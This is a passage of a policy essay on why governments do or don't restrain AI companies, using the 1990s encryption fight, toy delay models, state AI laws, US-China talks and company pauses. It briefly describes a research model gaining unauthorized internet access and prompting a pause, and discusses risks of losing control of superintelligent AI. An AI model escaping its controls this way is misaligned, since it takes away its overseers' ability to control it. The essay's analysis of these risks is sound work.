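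Factions do more to explain the timing. Police wanted court-ordered access to particular suspects' messages, while intelligence agencies wanted to collect messages widely without anyone noticing. As the proposals came to suit the police, the intelligence agencies pushed less hard for them. In 1999 a bill to free encryption exports had passed five committees and was heading to the House floor, and Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. By changing the rules itself, the administration avoided a law that would have taken the decision away from it. But the companies were mostly on the same side, so this wasn't a contest between rival alliances of companies and officials.

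A 2003 study by Pednekar-Magal and Shields argued that the White House gave up because Congress would otherwise have forced it to. Jarvis and Martin's interviewees gave Congress little weight, but they were asked about the end of escrow. The strongest pressure from Congress came two years later, over exports, so the two studies may each be right about a different decision.

The shared outlook account explains the escrow debate less well. Thirteen of the sixteen experts on the National Research Council panel had security clearances, and many had served in government. Opponents of the administration's policy expected people with that background to support it, but the panel did not. Gore, the administration's best-known enthusiast for the internet, had at first backed escrow. Baker's observation that "nobody looked too closely" at the claim that escrow would ruin foreign sales might fit Kwak's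 view, but officials had some reason to believe the claim, since the European Commission rejected escrow in October 1997.

The reversal account gets the order of events backwards. Encryption began as a military technology, and companies won by persuading officials that it had become an ordinary part of business software. AI companies would struggle to make that argument now, having told officials that their models may decide the contest with China.

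The government later recovered some of what it had lost, in ways that the public outcome of the dispute does not show. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA program to put hidden weaknesses into commercial encryption. One toolkit from RSA, a company that had fought escrow, used by default a random number generator that the NSA had reportedly sabotaged. Jarvis and Martin think the NSA may have turned to secret methods because it had lost in public.

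### Accounts that fit every outcome

Interpreted loosely enough, all four accounts can fit almost any result. There is always some exchange, some official is always on the winner's side, people who deal with each other always share some beliefs, and a historian can choose when a reversal began. An outcome doesn't support an account that would have fitted the opposite outcome equally well.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a combined account loses by being vague. Suppose there are five disputes. Under the capture reading, companies have an 80% chance of winning each, while under a vague combined account either side might win, which amounts to a 50% chance.

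| Account | Result | Probability it gave to that exact record |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Companies win four of five | 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 8.2% |
| Vague combination | Companies win four of five | 0.5⁵ = 3.1% |
| Capture | Companies win three of five | 0.8³ × 0.2² = 2.0% |
| Vague combination | Companies win three of five | 0.5⁵ = 3.1% |

With the more even record, the vague account comes out ahead by about 1.5 to 1, and rightly, since believing it is better than being confidently wrong. But it predicts no better than a coin toss, so it doesn't help with the next dispute. A combined account that named each winner in advance with 80% confidence, and was right all five times, would have given the record a probability of 33%, more than ten times the probability under the vague account.

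The exchange explanation can be made specific enough to attempt a prediction if an analyst writes down, before a dispute is settled, what each side would lose by walking away. In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon both had fairly little to lose, since the contract was a small part of Anthropic's revenue and other companies were willing to supply the military. Exchange therefore predicts that they would part ways, and they did. It doesn't predict the government's attempt to take away Anthropic's other customers as well.

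## What each reading implies for restraining unsafe development

The accounts in the previous section try to predict who wins a dispute between a company and the government, but people who want governments to hold back unsafe models need to know why governments don't already do so.

### A model of the decision to delay

A small model shows why the answer matters. It uses invented numbers and is only an illustration. Suppose that a government orders a company to delay an unsafe model only if

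**H > aB + rL**

H is the harm that the delay would avert, B is the company's loss from waiting, and L is what officials think the country would lose to a rival state during the delay. The weights a and r show how much the government cares about each loss. If H is 10, B is 4 and L is 5, a government that gave both losses a weight of 1 would compare a harm of 10 with a total loss of 9 and order the delay.

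A captured government cares too much about the company (a = 3) and little about the rival (r = 0.2). A government enlisting companies against a rival has the opposite priorities (a = 0.2, r = 3). The table shows the right side of the formula for each government, and the delay happens only where that total is below 10.

| | Captured government | Enlisting government |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 + 1 = 13 | 0.8 + 15 = 15.8 |
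| After halving a | 6 + 1 = **7** | 0.4 + 15 = 15.4 |
| After halving L | 12 + 0.5 = 12.5 | 0.8 + 7.5 = **8.3** |
| If L fell to zero | 12 + 0 = 12 | 0.8 + 0 = **0.8** |

At the start, neither government acts. Halving the company's influence changes only the captured government's decision, and halving the perceived loss to the rival changes only the enlisting government's. The last row suggests that a credible Chinese agreement to wait too would help tell them apart, because an enlisting government would then have almost no reason to refuse a delay, while a captured one would still refuse.

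The two readings merge if companies can influence the government's estimate of L. Suppose the true loss to the rival is 3. The enlisting government's total is then 0.8 + 9 = 9.8, and it narrowly decides to order the delay. If the companies persuade officials that the loss would be 5, the total goes back up to 15.8. These officials hardly care about the company's profits and sincerely believe they are protecting the country, yet the company gets the release it wanted. Carpenter and Moss could call this capture, even though the officials would see it as strategy. Lowering the value of a wouldn't help because it is already close to zero, but an estimate of Chinese capabilities from people who don't work for American AI companies would.

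Companies can also influence officials' estimate of H, since they hold most of the test results. If officials think H is 8 instead of 10, even the government with weights of 1 lets the model go ahead.

### Remedies for capture

Independent testing staff would give officials their own estimate of H. A captured government would still care as much about the company, but it could change its decision if the testers found a large enough danger. In the model, an H of 14 is enough to change the captured government's decision, and an H of 16 changes the decisions of both governments.

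In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led, targeted probationary employees across the government. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which cites a Vox report, this meant dismissing most of the federal employees who worked on AI, including AI safety. Musk owned an AI company, but the cuts were not limited to AI staff, so they are poor evidence that he was trying to get rid of his own regulators.

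More testers would also need something to do with their findings, because the Commerce Department's testing center can't block a release.

Conflict-of-interest rules address industry capture more directly, but they would not have covered the clearest case of influence. When David Sacks phoned Trump in May 2026 about the planned review of new models, he had already left his White House post. Federal limits on former officials mainly cover lobbying on someone else's behalf, and don't stop a private citizen from giving the president an opinion. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who reportedly made similar calls, weren't officials either. The main federal conflict-of-interest law also exempts the president, so it wouldn't apply to Trump's reported Nvidia shares. Requiring the White House to publish its contacts with companies about a pending order would probably do more, because outsiders could compare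 the calls with changes in the text.

State laws bypass the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic takes in $1 million in roughly eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of revenue, so the laws have to work mostly through publicity and lawsuits.

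Neither law lets an official delay a model. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban before she signed the bill. Industry groups had lobbied against the bill, so this is another conflict case that ended with weaker restraints, although companies still have to disclose more than they would without the law. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

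In the model, state laws may do more against enlistment than against capture, though people usually propose them as a remedy for capture. A governor doesn't have to equip an army and isn't responsible for the contest with China, so r should be low in a state capital. But the companies' losses may weigh more there than in Washington, especially in California, where the industry employs many people and pays a lot of tax. A state also can't protect a company from the Pentagon, and Congress could override state laws.

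### What the United States and China put in writing

An agreement between states would reduce L, because a rival that also waits gains nothing from the delay. The two governments discussed AI at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen on November 19.

After the September summit, China and the US said in statements that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese statement was a single page with few details. The White House fact sheet, which was a little fuller, said the two governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and that the dialogue would cover its risks and benefits. Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that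 it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other.

In Shenzhen the leaders sounded further apart. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a less established source, reports that they still agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

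Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim a day later, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements.

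| Term | Who announced it | In a written statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Yes |
| Dialogue on AI | Both governments, September | Yes |
| "Guardrails" | Trump, November | No details |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, November | No |

The last row relies on Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), which found no such agreement in the statements released after the talks. China's account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work. The governments can put such commitments in writing when they want to, as the White House did in November 2024, when its account of a meeting between Xi and President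 Biden said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent's version is fairly close to Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons, one of the two limits for which the Pentagon had penalized the company. This supports the view that officials objected mainly to a supplier having a veto, and less to the limit itself.

None of the four terms would delay a model or limit what either country may build, so they hardly affect L. The incident channel could still be valuable, because it might stop an accident from turning into a war. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written before the September summit, predicted roughly this result, with the talks helping to manage crises but leaving the race for better models "largely untouched". Its proposed agenda included tests for dangerous capabilities and notice before either side releases a model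 with high-risk hacking or biological skills. Notice would be the more useful of the two for restraint, since each government would have less reason to fear a surprise.

The law professor Gilad Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, thinks that the idea of a race keeps such agreements weak. By his count, the only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit on AI safety in 2023, was to meet again. The September statements go slightly further.

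Enlistment also makes agreement harder. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington will put national security ahead of a company's safety commitments. American analysts often assume that Beijing already effectively controls its AI companies. Each government then has more reason to tighten control over its own companies, which seems to confirm the other's fears.

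### Protecting companies and limiting emergency powers

If the government punishes companies for setting limits, Congress could forbid this. For instance, it could amend the 2018 law behind the surviving designation of Anthropic to say that a supplier doesn't "manipulate" a product by openly enforcing its terms or by training a model to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon could still buy from other suppliers.

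This protection would have done little for restraint in Anthropic's case, since the Pentagon had other suppliers. It would matter more for a company whose model had no close substitute. The usual objection, that elected officials and not vendors should decide how the country defends itself, is also strongest in that case. Congress would have to write the protection so that a company could be stricter than the law requires but could not ignore an order to wait.

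Emergency powers raise a similar problem. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but the act has also supported oversight. According to the Cairo Review, Biden's 2023 executive order relied on it to make developers of powerful models share their safety test results and report large computing clusters. If Congress had barred the act's use in AI policy, the government would have lost those reports too. The shutdown of Fable 5 shows that a government can stop a release, but it also depended on a power that officials could use immediately and without giving reasons.

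Congress's record of controlling emergency powers isn't encouraging. A 1976 law lets it vote to end a national emergency, but since a 1983 Supreme Court decision the president can veto the resolution. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. An order that expires after a fixed time unless Congress renews it would be a stronger check, because the president would need Congress's support to keep it in force, instead of only enough votes to prevent an override of his veto.

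Even a strong check helps only if legislators have different priorities from the president. On China, legislators often want more confrontation, as bills to tighten chip exports show. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A Congress with a higher r than the White House would renew orders that speed up military AI but not orders that delay a model. It would be safer to require a vote before an order can make a company remove safeguards or supply a model for war. An order to delay a model could take effect immediately, with reasons published within a few weeks.

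The Cairo Review expects the government's powers over releases to grow more through improvised responses to further crises than through legislation. If so, Congress would do better to set limits on those powers before the next crisis, because officials will want as much freedom as possible during a crisis.

### Companies that pause on their own

Companies can also restrain themselves, but their promises to do so have weakened. From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic withdrew that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping training while competitors kept going wouldn't help anyone. The new policy similarly argues that if careful developers stop and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace.

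Anthropic published the change on February 24, the day Hegseth gave it his ultimatum. There is no evidence that the Pentagon asked for the change, and Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand two days later. Anthropic's reasoning also predated the ultimatum. Abiri quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling Congress in 2023 that a pause in American AI development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values.

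A small change to the model represents Anthropic's position. A pause by one company averts only the harm that its competitors wouldn't cause anyway. If there is an 80% chance that one of them releases something equally dangerous in the meantime, the harm averted falls from 10 to 2, while the company still loses 4. A rule that made every developer wait would keep the harm averted at 10 and reduce the company's loss, since nobody could take its customers during the delay. Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise is therefore a fairly good reason for regulation, though a convenient one, because every company in a race can use it.

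State law may make strict promises to pause rarer, because SB 53 makes a developer liable for breaking its own published safety framework. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification, but a strict promise still carries a legal risk that a vague policy avoids. This risk doesn't seem to have been Anthropic's reason. Regulators could remove the problem by setting a minimum standard themselves.

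OpenAI had emphasized pausing less beforehand, but it paused work twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, according to an Axios article about the company's plans to rewrite its safety rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader second pause, in which the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When the work resumed, frontier training had no live internet connection, and a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

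There is no evidence that officials ordered either pause. The pauses show that a leading company can interrupt its most important work during a race, which a strict version of the race argument would not predict. But the September pause lasted 11 days, so the company probably lost little by it. OpenAI was also protecting itself, because a model that escapes its controls endangers the company first. Delaying a finished product for six months because it mainly threatens people outside the company would be a much harder test of restraint.

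### The case against trading safety for a lead

Both the companies and the officials who decline to wait usually assume that a lead over China is worth some extra risk. Abiri calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and summarizes it as a plan to win first and tidy up later. It makes sense, he argues, only if three things are true:

- A burst of speed produces a lead that rivals can't quickly erase.
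- Safety rules slow development enough to matter.
- Getting there first adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index against the first. On a public website where users compare chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. It shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted nearly twelve times as much private AI investment in 2024. Abiri attributes this partly to the price of running a model at a given level of performance, which fell 280-fold in about two years. Companies also published many of their models, and researchers took what they knew with them when they changed jobs.

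Some of these figures exaggerate how quickly China caught up. Abiri also cites MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Once the leading models answer most questions on a test correctly, the gap has to shrink, even if one model remains much better at harder tasks. But more recent estimates of the lead are still in months. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best public closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models lagged by six to seven months in hacking skills.

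A short lead can support either side. Opponents of delay can say that waiting six months would more than use up the lead. Abiri's supporters can answer that if China can close a gap in a few months, so can the United States, and falling behind for a while would do no lasting damage. The disagreement is about whether there will be a period when a few months decide the outcome, for example because AI systems have begun to improve themselves very quickly. If there will be, L is very large near that period and fairly small before it.

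The evidence against the second assumption doesn't apply well to a mandatory delay. Abiri says that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that some companies find good governance speeds up their work, and that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. This is plausible for rules on testing and disclosure. But a six-month delay postpones a release by six months even if it is well designed, and environmental standards never required carmakers to stop selling cars while they developed cleaner ones.

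On the third assumption, Abiri looks at three periods. In the near term, unregulated AI helps with hacking and disinformation. Later, it could give small groups the skills to make biological weapons. In the long run, competition could lead countries to deploy systems that nobody can control. A lead over China doesn't protect Americans from a model that an American company released too early. This is probably Abiri's best argument, because it holds even if the lead lasts.

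### Three risks of a race, and the case for staying ahead

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung extend the argument to superintelligence in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A country that races faces three risks. The first is that it could lose. The second is that it could provoke a war, since neither side can count the other's AI capabilities as it counts missiles, and both may fear a sudden shift in power. Rendall and his colleagues doubt that leaders would attack a nuclear-armed rival over what still sounds like science fiction, but think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. The third risk is that people lose control of the AI, in which case no country wins.

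Racing makes the third risk worse because it is quicker to build a powerful system without making it safe. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed worse. Schmidt and Wang had helped encourage that attitude themselves, since both had spent years urging Washington to move faster because of China.

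Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argues that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to work on safety, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and his coauthors reply that this requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence first without attacking, and to accept American terms afterward. It also requires an American government that would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. An American monopoly on the technology could also help a dictator in the United States.

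Supporters of close ties between the state and the companies have a better reply than Aschenbrenner's, which is that a government that can compel companies can also stop them. If loss of control is the main danger, a government that firmly controls a few companies may be able to prevent it more reliably than a government that has to persuade dozens of independent companies. The model partly supports this. Once L is zero, the enlisting government favors the delay by a wide margin and orders it, and it already has the means to enforce it. Until then, the government doesn't want to use its power to restrain development, so having that power doesn't help.

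The second part of the reply is that a country which delays alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival releases an equally dangerous model during the delay. The delay then averts an expected loss of 5 instead of 10. This is less than the total of 9 for the government that counts both losses at face value, so even that government won't order the delay. This is a serious problem for unilateral delay, even without capture or exaggerated fears.

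How much this matters depends on how careful China is and how fast it is moving. Rendall and his coauthors don't think China is racing to superintelligence now, but they worry that American talk of a race could make it start. Even without racing, though, China could overtake a country that had a three-month lead and stopped for six months. An order to stop a model also has drawbacks abroad. The Cairo Review argues that if Washington can restrict American models without warning or explanation, foreign customers will have more reason to choose Chinese open models, which nobody can withdraw.

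An agreement to wait together would avoid the problem, but each side would have to check that the other was complying. Rendall and his coauthors doubt that limits on AI's capabilities would last in any case, since better algorithms will eventually let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware. They have more hope for sharing safety research, which doesn't require trust because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. For much the same reason, the United States gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization.

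AI safety work is harder to share selectively. A method that makes a model follow its operators' intentions more reliably also makes it a better weapon, and tools for finding software flaws help attackers as well as defenders. The Cairo Review said that any proposal to share even a defensive version of Mythos with China would be "politically radioactive" in Washington.
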